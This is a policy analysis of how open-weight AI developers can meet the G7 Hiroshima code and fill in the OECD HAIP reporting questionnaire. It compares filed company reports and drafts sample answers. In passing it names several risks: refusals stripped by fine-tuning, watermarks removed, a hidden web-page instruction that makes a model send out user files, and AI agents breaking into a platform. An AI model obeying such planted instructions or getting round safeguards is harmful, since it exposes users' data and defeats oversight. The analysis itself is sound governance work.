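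Testing whether one model derives from another is useful for Action 2 mainly because it can find derivatives whose makers did not name the base model. But comparing every model on a platform the size of Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise tests, according to Casper and colleagues, and current methods work poorly on models merged from several parents. A developer can run a narrower search, such as checking the 50 most downloaded models of the same size as its own.

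Few developers report doing any of this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of 16 prominent open-weight models, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss, and found no mention of provenance measures. Some developers may have used such measures without documenting them, but an undisclosed watermark is of little help to a newspaper checking a recording.

The phrase "where technically feasible" means a developer need not promise a watermark that survives everything, but the developer still has little excuse for leaving one out of the software it distributes. The watermark should be on by default, since most people, including some who misuse the model, will run it with the default settings. The model card should list the changes known to remove the watermark and warn readers that a missing watermark proves nothing about a text's origin. Whether to publish the detector is harder to decide,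 because a public detector lets journalists check a text but also lets a forger edit a text until the detector no longer flags it. For a model likely to be used in fraud, the developer might run the detector as a service that limits the number of checks.

### Whether anyone can meet Action 2 with public weights

Researchers disagree about what Action 2 can mean for open models. Some would shift the duty to testing before release. Tse and colleagues, for instance, want mitigation to concentrate on measures that take effect before release or keep working afterwards. This is sound for dangers that testers can foresee, but people find new ways to use old weights. Casper and colleagues point out that a little further training and longer reasoning can raise a model well above its advertised ability, and that researchers understand this potential poorly in open models. Tests on release day also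 cannot include tools that nobody has built yet. A developer has to keep monitoring after release to learn whether its tests were any good.

Others would have developers share the duty to monitor and respond with platforms and deployers. Tse and colleagues see platforms and deployers as the main places left for identity checks and monitoring. They add that China's national cybersecurity standards committee wants model providers and open-source communities to write common rules and tell users about their security responsibilities. Action 2 gives some support for sharing the duty, since the G7 encourages developers to reduce risks "in collaboration with other stakeholders". But the code places no duties on those stakeholders, and Tse and colleagues treat it as an open question who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes. A shared duty may go unperformed unless the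 developer gets a named person at each large host to agree to pass on reports.

Monitoring by others should also have a limit. The *International AI Safety Report*'s November update warns that overly broad monitoring could enable surveillance of legitimate research and users. A hospital may choose open weights so that no outside company sees its patients' data, and a developer that built a reporting channel into the model would take that benefit away. Shared monitoring can reasonably cover public platforms and commercial hosts, but it should not reach private machines, even though the worst misuse is hardest to see there.

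That remaining gap is the main argument for keeping the most capable models closed. Tse and colleagues accept this argument for models in their red zone. Casper and colleagues are more divided. They think that publishing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, even with safeguards, but that keeping others closed might concentrate power or hold back science.

Opponents can point to the defenders who use open models. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 helped contain the attack where leading American models failed, and safety guardrails got in the defenders' way. The case is a good argument against giving defenders only models that refuse to discuss attacks. It is a weaker argument for publishing weights, because a company can give vetted defenders a less restricted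 model without publishing its weights.

Staged release, which Z.AI used for GLM-5.3, lets a developer do part of Action 2 before it publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release in any of the 16 sets of documents. They also discuss splitting a model so that the user's machine runs most of it and the developer's server runs the rest, which would let the developer still shut the model off. In small models, however, attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and nobody has established how much of a large model a developer would have to hold back.

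A developer can judge whether it could meet Action 2 after releasing its model by considering the worst report it might plausibly receive on day 30. If the worst report is the document leak in the timeline, the harm is limited and deployers can protect themselves, so the developer can meet Action 2. If the worst report is that a modified copy gives a novice working help with a pathogen, the only adequate response would be to recall every copy, which is impossible. A developer whose tests make such a report plausible should therefore not publish the weights.

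## Completing the OECD report for an open-weight model

A developer that has tested, documented and begun to monitor a model can describe that work publicly through the OECD's reporting framework. The framework's questions concern the organisation as a whole and none is about publishing weights, so an open-weight developer has to raise the subject in its answers to questions that fit a hosted service better.

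### Who can file, and what the OECD does with a report

To be eligible, an organisation must be in an OECD member country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.

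These conditions exclude some important publishers of open weights. Bogen and colleagues list 13 countries whose governments belong to the Friends Group but whose organisations cannot file. One is the United Arab Emirates, where the Technology Innovation Institute publishes the open-weight Falcon models. China, where DeepSeek and Z.AI are based, appears to meet none of the conditions.

The kind of organisation filing the report matters much less. The OECD designed the framework for developers of advanced AI systems but now also welcomes reports from companies that only use such systems, and a Korean preparatory school was among the first to file.

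Under the OECD's rules, an organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes the report in full, so a developer should leave out anything that would help an attacker. The OECD can also request supporting information, which it does not publish, or a further submission during the year.

OECD staff do not check whether the answers are true, so the OECD will probably learn of a false answer only if an outsider points it out. The OECD displays the organisation's name and logo under the "HAIP Brand", but this is not an endorsement. It may remove an organisation that acted against its own report, gave false information, ignored a request or let its report lapse.

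An open-weight developer can meet the standard "to the best of its knowledge" while knowing little about how its model is used. Its statement that "we know of no serious incidents" may be true only because the people running the model have never contacted it.

Organisations must renew their reports at least every 12 months. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook*, a guide for filers, noted that when an organisation updated its report, readers could no longer see the earlier version. This is a particular problem for open weights, because people may still be running a model three years after its developer described the tests. The OECD now lets readers browse by reporting period, so it may keep old reports, but a developer should still archive a dated copy beside each model.

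Much of the work of filing is gathering documents and getting departments to agree on the wording. The Japanese telecoms company KDDI told Ema and colleagues that it had used generative AI to draft answers from its public documents within seconds, and that staff then checked them. This works only if the public documents contain the necessary information. The model card for Rakuten AI 3.0, for example, has no safety results.

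Developers that comply with EU law can also reuse their evidence. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026), by two authors from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, reports that 80% of the questions in the current version of the OECD questionnaire touch on EU requirements. Of those, 58% align strongly or partly, or about 46% of all questions. A developer that uses the EU's open-source exemption will have less to reuse, because it need not keep the same technical documentation.

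### From the 2024 pilot to version 2.0

At a meeting in Trento in March 2024, G7 ministers committed to monitoring how organisations apply the code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from 17 organisations, including Meta and the French company Mistral AI, both of which publish weights. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested the questionnaire between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

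The OECD launched the first version on 7 February 2025 and published 19 reports that spring. By November it had published 24, but neither Meta nor Mistral AI had filed one. Mistral AI has since pledged to file under the new version.

The OECD tested that version with organisations from seven countries and launched it on 28 May 2026. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, according to the OECD (2026). The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published in November, counted 31 reports submitted between June and September. The OECD will use reports submitted by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis.

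The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections:

1. risk identification and evaluation
2. risk management and information security
3. transparency reporting
4. governance and incident management
5. content authentication and provenance (tracing where content came from)
6. research and investment in safety
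7. benefits to people and the world

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps these sections and has 31 numbered questions with more than 40 lettered follow-ups, so it may not be shorter. It is easier to complete, though, because many answers are now tick-boxes with space for an explanation.

The OECD dropped the two questions that mentioned the UN's development goals and now asks about public benefit in general. It also reduced the question on how a developer's public documents reflect significant new releases to a tick-box for updating them "at or before major product releases". The second change matters for open weights because each release is permanent.

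The main additions cover the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "unreasonable", the control of AI agents (systems that act through tools with some independence), and the publication of anonymised usage statistics. An open-weight developer can supply usage statistics for its own service, but only download counts for copies that others run.

Filers now state whether they are model developers, application developers or deployers, and symbols show which questions the OECD recommends for each role. Asterisks mark the required questions. Question 13, on monitoring and responding after deployment, has no asterisk, and neither do the follow-ups on how watermarks work. But the OECD also tells organisations to answer every question, in rules on a page still headed as a pilot, so it is unclear whether it would accept a blank answer. An open-weight developer should answer question 13 anyway, because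 it covers what readers will most want to know about a model that other people are running.

### What the questionnaires cover on weights

In the first version, the OECD asked how organisations protect their most valuable secrets, "for example by limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights". The next sentence was about storing weights securely. The passage covered only theft and leaks, and no question covered how a developer decides to publish weights.

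Version 2.0 does not fill the gap. It mentions weights once, in a tick-box under question 11.C for storing "model weights, datasets, and algorithms" in secure environments. Because it drops the word "unreleased", a developer whose main model is free to download may seem to contradict itself by ticking the box, but careless with its unpublished weights if it does not. Version 2.0 mentions open source only in examples of safety tools and content authentication projects.

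Question 2.A, on how an organisation decides to deploy a model or system, comes closest to covering the release of weights. The OECD asks who has authority, what evidence they need, who must approve and which safeguards must be in place, and it gives "phased release" as one example. Publishing weights is a form of deployment, so a developer can explain that decision here. It does not have to, however, and a company that publishes its weights could submit the same answers as one that does not.

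| Subject | First version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to release | 1.c | 1A and 2.A |
| Security of weights | 2.g.ii | 11.C and 11.E |
| Vulnerability reports | 1.e, 1.f and 2.g.iii | 3, 4 and 12 |
| Information to outsiders | 3.a, 3.b and 3.d | 15, 16 and 18 |
| Incidents and monitoring | 2.h and 4.d to 4.f | 2.B, 13 and 23 |
| Provenance | 5.a and 5.b | 26 and 27 |

### Sample answers

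No company has filed the samples below, and their figures are invented. The samples use the company from the earlier timeline, which received a report of a flaw 30 days after publishing a near-frontier model. That company publishes the weights of Model A and runs a hosted service, Service B.

The company should begin by stating what its answers cover. Ema and colleagues advise filers to name their role, their intended readers and the level at which they are reporting (a model, a service or the whole organisation). Version 2.0 has a field for the role only, so the rest has to go into the first free-text answer:

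> Our answers cover the whole company, and we write mainly for businesses that run our models. Where our practice differs between Model A, which anyone can download, and Service B, which only we operate, we describe each separately.

The roles do not quite fit someone who adapts another developer's model. The OECD describes model developers as organisations that design, build and train models, and it has no category for makers of derivative models or for hosting platforms. The Tokyo company that fine-tunes a foreign model on medical Japanese could tick "model developer", add under "other" that it adapts an existing model, and give the base model's exact version.

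**Fitness to leave development.** An empty answer to question 2.A would be "We conduct rigorous red-teaming and deploy only models that meet our high safety standards." Any developer could write that about any model. A useful answer shows what could have stopped the release:

> Our head of safety decides whether to publish weights. In January she set the test scores that would stop publication. In May we tested Model A as released, a copy we had trained not to refuse, and copies we had trained further on biology and hacking. The biology copy scored 31% on a virology test, below our limit of 40%. We offered the model through Service B for six weeks before we published the weights. We tested only in Japanese and English.

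A biologist who thinks 40% is too high can now dispute it. A deployer in Brazil can learn from the last sentence that nobody has tested the model in Portuguese. In its answer to 1A, the company should also state whether it sets a lower limit for models it will publish than for models it will only host.

Few developers could write such an answer today. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one followed all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most followed none. A developer that tested only the released version should say so, because readers will otherwise assume it tested more.

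**Security of weights.** The company can tick the storage box in 11.C and explain it in 11.E, which is a required free-text question:

> We publish the weights of Model A. We keep all other weights on restricted servers, including the test copies that do not refuse requests, and we sign the published files so that users can detect substituted files.

**Vulnerability reporting.** "We accept reports from third parties and promptly develop patches" would be a fair answer for a hosted service, where a patch reaches everyone. For open weights it leaves out the difficult part. The company could write:

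> Anyone can write to our security address, and we promise not to sue people who test their own copies in good faith. We cannot patch copies that people have downloaded, so we publish corrected weights and a filter. We warn hosting companies and the makers of the 20 most used derivatives before we announce a flaw.

The table of contacts in question 3A has rows for users, business customers, auditors and the media, among others, but none for makers of derivatives or hosting platforms, so the company has to add them under "other". It should also tick the box in question 4 for disclosure programmes with legal protection, if it offers that protection.

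**Information to outsiders.** A developer with a three-sentence warning in its model card could answer "We publish model cards and share evaluation results with stakeholders as appropriate" and attach a working link. The OECD would check that the link opens. It is better to put the results in the answer itself:

> The card for Model A, version 1.1, gives refusal rates of 96% with our filter, 88% without it, and 61% after fine-tuning on ordinary customer-service data. We sent the full biology results to a government safety institute three weeks before publication. We have not published a list of our training datasets.

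The version number matters because the company may revise the card while people still use the old weights. The sentence about datasets belongs under question 18, the only one in version 2.0 that the OECD recommends for model developers alone.

**Incidents and monitoring.** The most misleading empty answer is "We monitor our systems continuously and have had no serious incidents." It can be true of the hosted service and still tell readers nothing about the downloaded model. The company has an incident to report:

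> We monitor requests to Service B. We cannot see how people use their own copies of Model A, so we rely on reports, summaries from hosting companies and a weekly search for altered versions. In one serious incident this year, a hidden instruction in a web page could make the model send out a user's files. We published corrected weights 14 days after the first report. Two weeks later, 12 of the 20 derivatives we retested no longer had the flaw. We do not know how many private copies still have it.

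This answer would make the company look worse than a rival that had found nothing because it had not looked. Both companies could tick the "Conduct post-deployment monitoring" box in Version 2.0.

Question 14, on agents, has a similar weakness. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), 26 of the 31 organisations that filed under version 2.0 build or deploy agents, but only eight of them describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data the agent can reach. The controls listed in 14.A, such as approval for sensitive actions and logs of the agent's actions, are mostly part of the software around a model, so a developer that publishes only weights could tick "not applicable" even if it trained the model to use tools. Such a developer should mention that training and name the controls deployers need to add.

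**Provenance.** For question 27, a company could simply tick "yes" and "latent disclosure", which means hidden information such as a watermark. In 27.D the OECD suggests describing any tests of whether people can remove it, and a good answer takes up the suggestion:

> The software that we distribute with Model A adds a watermark by default, which anyone can switch off. Our detector found the watermark in 94 of 100 unedited texts and in 22 of 100 texts that another program had reworded. A missing watermark does not show that a person wrote the text.

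The OECD recommends question 26, on telling people they are dealing with an AI system, for application developers and deployers. A developer that only publishes weights can answer that the notice is up to whoever builds the product, and point to the part of its model card that recommends including one.

Small developers can answer far more briefly. The university group could write "We read the model's discussion page every week and do no other monitoring", which is more informative than a page of policy. Ema and colleagues advise against leaving gaps blank and suggest phrases such as "not yet implemented", with a date for the next step. That advice doesn't work for recalling a published model, which is impossible, so a developer who writes "not yet" would be making a promise it cannot keep.

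### What two studies found wrong with the framework

Bogen and colleagues examined the 24 reports filed by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one concentrated on a model, so readers could seldom compare two companies on the same point. Many answers did not distinguish current practices from planned ones, and few included measurements. The researchers partly attributed these problems to the questions, many of which took the form "does your organisation do X?"

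They were also unsure whom the reports were for. A hospital choosing a model needs different information from a ministry drafting a law. About half the people surveyed knew the framework, but not in detail. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and similar channels, so awareness among the wider public is probably lower. Brookings receives unrestricted donations from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which had filed reports, but the study's criticisms do not obviously favour them.

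Their proposed remedies include separate guidance for each role, a mix of structured and open questions, examples of good answers, a statement of intended readers, and disclosure of any outside audit. They also suggest linking updates to major changes in a system. This would suit open weights better than a yearly deadline, because the developer's last chance to act on criticism comes just before it publishes the weights.

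*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) draws on interviews with people at 11 of the first 19 organisations to file, most of whom had drafted their company's answers. Interviewees found some questions unclear and did not know how much detail to give. Some were writing for international bodies such as the OECD, others for regulators, business customers, the public or their own colleagues. The paper suggests that each report should name its audience, and proposes a glossary and a less repetitive questionnaire. The interviews were anonymous, which should have encouraged candour, but eight organisations, including Anthropic, did not take part.

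The two studies differ on how far outsiders should judge the reports. When the Tokyo researchers showed companies a sample ranking, some objected strongly, and the researchers concluded that audits might be better handled outside the framework. Bogen and colleagues want filers to disclose which parts of a report an outsider has audited. Their proposal seems right for claims about decisions and procedures, which nobody can check by downloading the model. Outsiders can test many other claims about an open-weight model, such as its refusal rates, if the developer specifies the model version and the test.

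Bogen and colleagues do not discuss open release. The Tokyo researchers mention open-weight models once, as an example of a trend the framework can accommodate because it defines "advanced AI systems" broadly. Perhaps the first filers did not raise open release, or perhaps nobody asked them about it, since the researchers' published examples of interview questions do not include it.

The OECD adopted some of these remedies in version 2.0, notably the roles and the tick-boxes. The form still has no field for intended readers and no question about audits of the answers. The tick-boxes make it easier to count how many organisations follow a practice, but also easier to miss that a practice covers a company's own service but not its published model. The OECD could fix much of this by adding one required question on whether the organisation publishes the weights of any advanced model, who approved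 the release, and which of its other answers do not apply to downloaded copies.

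## What the filed reports say about open release

The OECD does not ask companies whether they publish weights, so a filed report covers open release only if the company brings it up. Four Japanese companies did so in 2025. Rakuten described its open models as a benefit to society, ABEJA said it takes reports of flaws through the page where it publishes its models, SoftBank mentioned the model cards it issues with public models, and Preferred Networks linked to a model on Hugging Face. In their answers on risk, security and incidents, none of the four explained what it does about copies of its models that other people have altered.

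### Who has filed

On 30 November 2026 the OECD's public list held 60 reports from about 44 organisations, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Fifteen organisations filed in both years. Google probably did too, because an unnamed American entry for 2026 looks just like the entry for Google's 2025 report.

Japanese organisations filed nine reports in 2025 and eight in 2026. French organisations filed none in 2025 and ten in 2026, the year France held the G7 presidency. Many of the newcomers, including the Paris transport operator RATP, the freelance marketplace Malt and the advertising company Criteo, use AI but do not publish models. The longer list therefore does not necessarily contain more information about open weights.

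Bogen and colleagues list the lengths of the 24 reports filed by late November 2025. The nine Japanese reports average 15 pages, and those from six large American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) average 31. But length is a poor guide to how well a report covers open release. ABEJA's 10-page report covers the subject more clearly than Google's 28-page one.

### Eight reports from 2025

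The table compares what Rakuten, ABEJA, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, NTT, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft wrote in 2025. For OpenAI and Microsoft, whose reports are 30 and 60 pages long, it covers only section 1, on identifying and evaluating risks, because tests of altered copies would belong there.

| Company | Open models | What it wrote about open release | Question | What it wrote about altered copies |
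|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten | Rakuten AI 7B and Rakuten AI 2.0 | It benefits society | 7.a, 7.c, 7.d | Nothing |
| ABEJA | Language models in a public repository | The repository is where people report flaws and where the company announces incidents | 1.e, 1.f, 4.e, 4.f | Nothing |
| Preferred Networks | PLaMo-100B | A link to the model, given as a source on training data | 3.d | Nothing |
| SoftBank | Sarashina2, through a subsidiary | Public models come with model cards | 3.a | Nothing in the answers on risk, security and incidents |
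| NTT | None mentioned | Nothing | None | Nothing |
| Google | Gemma | Open safety tools and the weights of AlphaFold 3, but not Gemma | 4.g, 5.b, 6.b, 7.a | Tests with added tools, but nothing on retrained copies (1.b) |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, released four months after filing | Nothing in section 1 | None | "Downstream misuse" by third parties, in a list of risks (1.a) |
| Microsoft | Phi | An open testing tool, but no open model in section 1 | 1.c | Nothing in section 1 |

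### Rakuten and the benefits of openness

Rakuten mentioned its open models three times, all in section 7, which covers benefits to people and the world. It presented Rakuten AI 2.0 as a way to widen access to AI, counted open releases towards the UN goals on education and on industry and innovation, and cited its free models as an example of cooperation with community groups. These benefits are plausible, since a small company or university that cannot pay for a hosted service can run the models for only the cost of its own computing.

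Rakuten did not discuss the risks of those releases in the other six sections. When asked about public documents on what a system can and cannot do, it said only that it planned to release "the relevant documents" to comply with laws and regulations. It answered "N/A" on how it shares risk evaluation results with outsiders, and "No" on whether it uses watermarks or labels. A promise to obey the law commits a developer to little if the law does not require the document. Rakuten AI 3.0 came out eleven months later with no published safety results.

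Rakuten also wrote that it adopts other companies' generative models only if they meet its security requirements, and that it builds guardrails to remove personal data and harmful material from model inputs and outputs. The guardrails protect only Rakuten's own services. In 2026 Rakuten built its flagship model on another developer's model, which made the security requirements more important, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the base model had to meet them.

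Rakuten's releases have also grown, from about 47 billion weights in Rakuten AI 2.0 to about 700 billion in Rakuten AI 3.0, roughly 15 times as many (Rakuten, 2026). Rakuten needs to describe its risk process again for the larger model, because its 2025 description covered the smaller one.

### ABEJA's repository

ABEJA was the only one of the eight companies to describe separate procedures for hosted and published models. It announces flaws and incidents on the system's screen if it runs the model as a service, and in the repository if anyone can download the model. An open-weight developer needs the repository notice because people who run their own copies will never see a notice in the company's product.

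The arrangement has weaknesses. Reports of flaws there are as public as those on Rakuten's discussion page, and ABEJA offers no rewards for finding flaws. A notice in the repository reaches only people who check it again, and a hospital with a working copy has little reason to do so.

In its answer to question 2.h, ABEJA claimed "real-time post-deployment monitoring" across its entire AI system. ABEJA can monitor software it hosts this way, but not a model on somebody else's computer. It distinguished between the two when describing how it announces incidents, but not when describing how it detects them.

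ABEJA's description of its testing before release is better. Its legal team assesses the risks before development starts, and the company releases only models that pass tests set in advance. It follows similar steps for large-scale additional training. This covers ABEJA's own changes to a model, not changes made by others, but a company that already tests its own retrained models could test a deliberately weakened copy in the same way.

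Two of ABEJA's answers on data are doubtful for a model that anyone can copy. ABEJA wrote that it prevents output resembling its training data by using an enormous volume of that data, but a model can still memorise passages that recur often. It also wrote that it protects confidential information essentially by training only on publicly available material, but a public web page may include a person's home address that she would not want a model to repeat.

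### Preferred Networks and the timing of its tests

In April 2025 Preferred Networks wrote, under question 1.c, that it was considering red-teaming for its language-model products. Under 1.f, it wrote that an outside organisation would carry out the tests, and under 2.e and 2.h that it runs them "as necessary". These answers don't make clear whether anyone had red-teamed PLaMo-100B, the company's 100-billion-weight model, which was already on Hugging Face. Bogen and colleagues found the same confusion between current and planned practice in many other reports.

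For PLaMo-100B, any serious flaw that turned up in later tests would already be in people's copies.

Preferred Networks also wrote that it discloses test results only if a contract requires it. A business customer can negotiate such a clause, but someone who downloads the weights has only the licence. Downloaders are therefore the least likely to get the results, though they need them most because they have to build their own safeguards.

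The company disclosed more about its training data. Its answer cited a blog post and papers on PLaMo-100B and included the Hugging Face link. Researchers could not get this information from the weights alone.

### SoftBank's model cards and fingerprints

SoftBank's language models come from its subsidiary SB Intuitions. In June 2024, SB Intuitions (2024) reported average scores for its Sarashina2 models on five Japanese question-answering and reading tests. It was still training a version with 70 billion weights at the time.

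SoftBank wrote in its filed report that it discloses the training environment, structure and limitations of "publicly available models" in model cards. It also ticked the box for safety evaluations among the contents of its public documents. It issues a new card whenever it revises a model. This answer comes closer to Action 3 than Rakuten's does, and anyone can check it against the cards.

SoftBank wrote that its commercial services must pass quality assurance and that it does not release those that fail. It is unclear whether this rule covers the open Sarashina models, because giving away a weights file is not obviously a commercial service.

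SoftBank is also researching fingerprinting, which marks a model so that its maker can later recognise it. Its purpose is commercial: to claim ownership of its models. Fingerprinting could also help with Action 2 by tracing unlabelled derivatives of Sarashina, though SoftBank did not mention this use.

SoftBank does not release all its models in the same way. In November 2025, it announced that businesses would use a lightweight model, Sarashina mini, through a hosted service (SoftBank, 2025), where the company can do the monitoring that the OECD asks about.

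### NTT as a contrast

NTT, Japan's largest telecoms group, reported on systems it runs for customers. Many of these systems look up documents in a customer's files and pass them to an existing language model, which NTT said it does not currently train further.

NTT's answers fit the questionnaire easily. It plans a help desk for each project and intends to monitor logs of each system's inputs and outputs. It also limits which documents a user can access and seeks outside red-teaming for models that the general public uses. Each of these measures depends on NTT operating the system, and it would lose most of them if it published a model for others to run.

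A reader can take NTT's answers about monitoring literally, but has to work out which models ABEJA's answers cover. This doesn't make NTT more transparent than the companies that publish weights. It keeps its training data private, and it leaves the labelling of AI-generated text to agreements with users because a label might spoil the experience.

### Sorting risks by use or by ability

The Japanese companies mostly judge risk by what people will use a system for. KDDI (2025) and NTT sort risks by use case, while ABEJA also considers the user and the content of the output. Rakuten reports that it assessed 48 use cases between January and March 2025.

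This method suits a company that builds a chatbot for a bank, because it knows who will use the chatbot and why. The publisher of a general-purpose model does not know who will use it or for what purpose. One person may use it to summarise school reports and another to write fraudulent letters.

SoftBank's version shows the problem most clearly. It assigns projects one of four risk levels based on sector, such as health care or finance, and other criteria, including number of users and revenue. A free model earns nothing directly, its users are hard to count, and it belongs to no sector. A team that applied these criteria mechanically could rate a very capable open model as low risk, and the model would then not go to the executive meeting, which is only for high-risk projects. SoftBank uses projected rather than current figures, which would help if someone projected downloads realistically.

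Several of these companies borrowed their categories from the EU's AI Act. SoftBank's levels run from prohibited to low, and NTT's from unacceptable to limited. The Act's own tiers apply to uses of AI, and it has separate rules for general-purpose models.

The American companies judge their most capable models by what the models can do. Google sets "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could help cause severe harm. Microsoft tracks three abilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and advanced autonomy. OpenAI rates abilities as "High" or "Critical" in several categories. This approach suits open release better, because a model has the same abilities on every computer, however its owner uses it. A Japanese developer could keep its use-based categories for its services and also test the abilities of any model whose weights it plans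 to publish.

### Google without Gemma

Google filed its report in April 2025, a month after it released Gemma 3, then its latest open-weight model. In its answers, Google mentioned Gemma only in the name of ShieldGemma, a set of filters that developers can add to check users' prompts and a model's replies. Google also mentioned that it had published SynthID-Text, its text-watermarking software, for others to use with their own models.

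AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules, is the only model that Google described as having open weights. Google listed it under social benefits in section 7, much as Rakuten did with its language models. At the time, researchers had to apply to Google for the weights, so access was more restricted than in an ordinary open release.

Several of Google's answers clearly describe Gemini, its closed model, rather than Gemma. Google wrote that it develops, trains and stores its frontier models on its own infrastructure and tries to prevent theft of their weights. It releases products in steps, first to staff, then to trusted testers, then to a small share of users. Google may not count Gemma as a frontier model, in which case these answers do not apply to it and readers have no information about how Google decides to publish Gemma's weights.

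One answer, from Google, comes close to addressing altered copies. Google tests frontier models with added "scaffolding" (software and tools built around a model) so that the results better reflect what other people are likely to build with them. The same reasoning applies to open weights, but people who have the weights can also retrain the model, and Google did not mention testing for that.

Google gives a separate account of Gemma where a rule requires one. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which follows the EU's template, names the models in the Gemma 4 family and states that Gemma 4 is not a modification of an earlier model. Companies have to identify the model on the EU's form, whereas the OECD asked Google to describe itself.

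### OpenAI before gpt-oss

OpenAI filed its report in April 2025, almost four months before it released gpt-oss, so it could not have described that release. Its answers still record how the company thought about safeguards while nearly all its important models were closed.

OpenAI wrote that most effective testing and mitigation happens after the main training run, because filtering the training data cannot deal with subtle harms that depend on context. This is reasonable for a hosted service, where OpenAI can train the model to refuse, screen its output, watch for abuse and correct all three later. For open weights, the evidence supports nearly the opposite, because people can remove refusals and filters more easily than they can restore missing knowledge. By August, OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, though with no clear effect.

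In the same report, OpenAI wrote that a model with "High" ability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before anyone deploys it. OpenAI did not have to say in August how that rule applies to open weights, because it had concluded that gpt-oss fell short of High. The rule would be difficult to satisfy for a more capable model. If the only safeguards are ones that users can remove, they seem unlikely to be sufficient, so the rule seems to imply that OpenAI should not publish the weights of any model it rates High.

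OpenAI also listed "downstream misuse" and unclear responsibility among the risks of letting third parties use its systems. It noted that fine-tuning can change how a system behaves, so a risk score may need rechecking. Neither remark was about published weights, but a developer could reuse both almost unchanged in an answer about derivative models.

### Microsoft's separate report on Phi

Microsoft publishes the weights of Phi, a family of small language models. In section 1 of its report, Microsoft described how its central red team tests the highest-risk systems and product teams test the rest. The open release it describes there is PyRIT, a program that automates red-teaming, which Microsoft made public in February 2024 so that other developers could test their own applications.

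Microsoft had published more specific information elsewhere. The technology news site DIGIT reported that, according to the company's own account of its responsible-AI work, its red team carried out 67 operations in 2024 and covered each new Phi release. A reader would want this information under question 1.c. It shows that Microsoft tests its open models before publishing them, but not whether the team tested copies with the refusals removed.

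Google, Microsoft and OpenAI mentioned open source in connection with safety tools. Google named its filters and watermarking code, Microsoft named its testing program, and OpenAI cited a joint project to give away online safety software. Publishing such tools helps small developers, and it is much easier to describe than releasing a capable model because a free testing tool poses few obvious risks.

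### From the first reports to the second

Most of the large companies have now filed twice. The OECD published 31 of the 35 reports from 2026 on 2 October. Between the two rounds, several filers released an important open model or withdrew one, so they had a specific decision to explain in their second reports.

| Company | First report | Second report | Open release in between |
|---|---|---|---|
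| OpenAI | April 2025 | October 2026 | gpt-oss, August 2025 |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | October 2026 | VibeVoice, published and partly withdrawn in August and September 2025 |
| Google | April 2025 | Probably October 2026 | Gemma 4, from April 2026 |
| Rakuten | April 2025 | October 2026 | Rakuten AI 3.0, March 2026 |

OpenAI has the easiest task because it published so much about gpt-oss when it released the model. A good second report would explain who approved the release, summarise the tests on copies trained to be dangerous, and state what has happened to the model in the 14 months since. Only the last of these would be new, and it would be the most valuable, because OpenAI's model card describes the model as it was on release day.

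Microsoft could first explain the VibeVoice withdrawal in its second report, under the question on monitoring and response after deployment. If that answer describes incident response only in general terms, readers will learn more about the withdrawal from the notice on the project's GitHub page.

Rakuten answered in 2025 that it planned to release documents to comply with the law. By the time of its second report, it had published a far larger model with a model card but no safety results.

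ABEJA, Preferred Networks and SoftBank had not filed again by 30 November 2026, so three of the four Japanese companies that mentioned open models in 2025 have no report under the new version. It would be unfair to infer much from this. The OECD asks for a renewal every 12 months, and the Preferred Networks and SoftBank reports were due for renewal in April 2026, before version 2.0 opened. ABEJA's was due on 18 November, 12 days before the list's date.

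KDDI, NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi, NTT, Salesforce and Anthropic filed again. Anthropic keeps the weights of its language models private, so it has no open release to explain. Amazon has filed only once, in October 2025.

Two companies that publish weights filed in only one year. The Israeli company AI21, known for its Jamba models, submitted a 12-page report in March 2025. The Canadian company Cohere, which has released the weights of several models for non-commercial use, first filed in 2026. Its report is useful because Cohere has to explain a middle position, in which anyone may download the files but a business needs a separate agreement to use them.

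### The OECD's analysis of September 2025

The OECD published its first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025. It drew on reports from 20 organisations, and the OECD said these reports gave the public unprecedented insight into the AI industry's inner workings.

The analysis came too early to cover two important sources on open weights. By the dates on the OECD's list, exactly 20 reports had appeared by the end of May 2025, and no more followed until October. OpenAI released gpt-oss, the best-documented open release by any filer, in August. ABEJA, which has separate procedures for hosted and published models, filed in November and gave the clearest account of how a filer handles incidents in an open model. The 20 reports did include those of Rakuten, Preferred Networks and SoftBank, which briefly mention open release.

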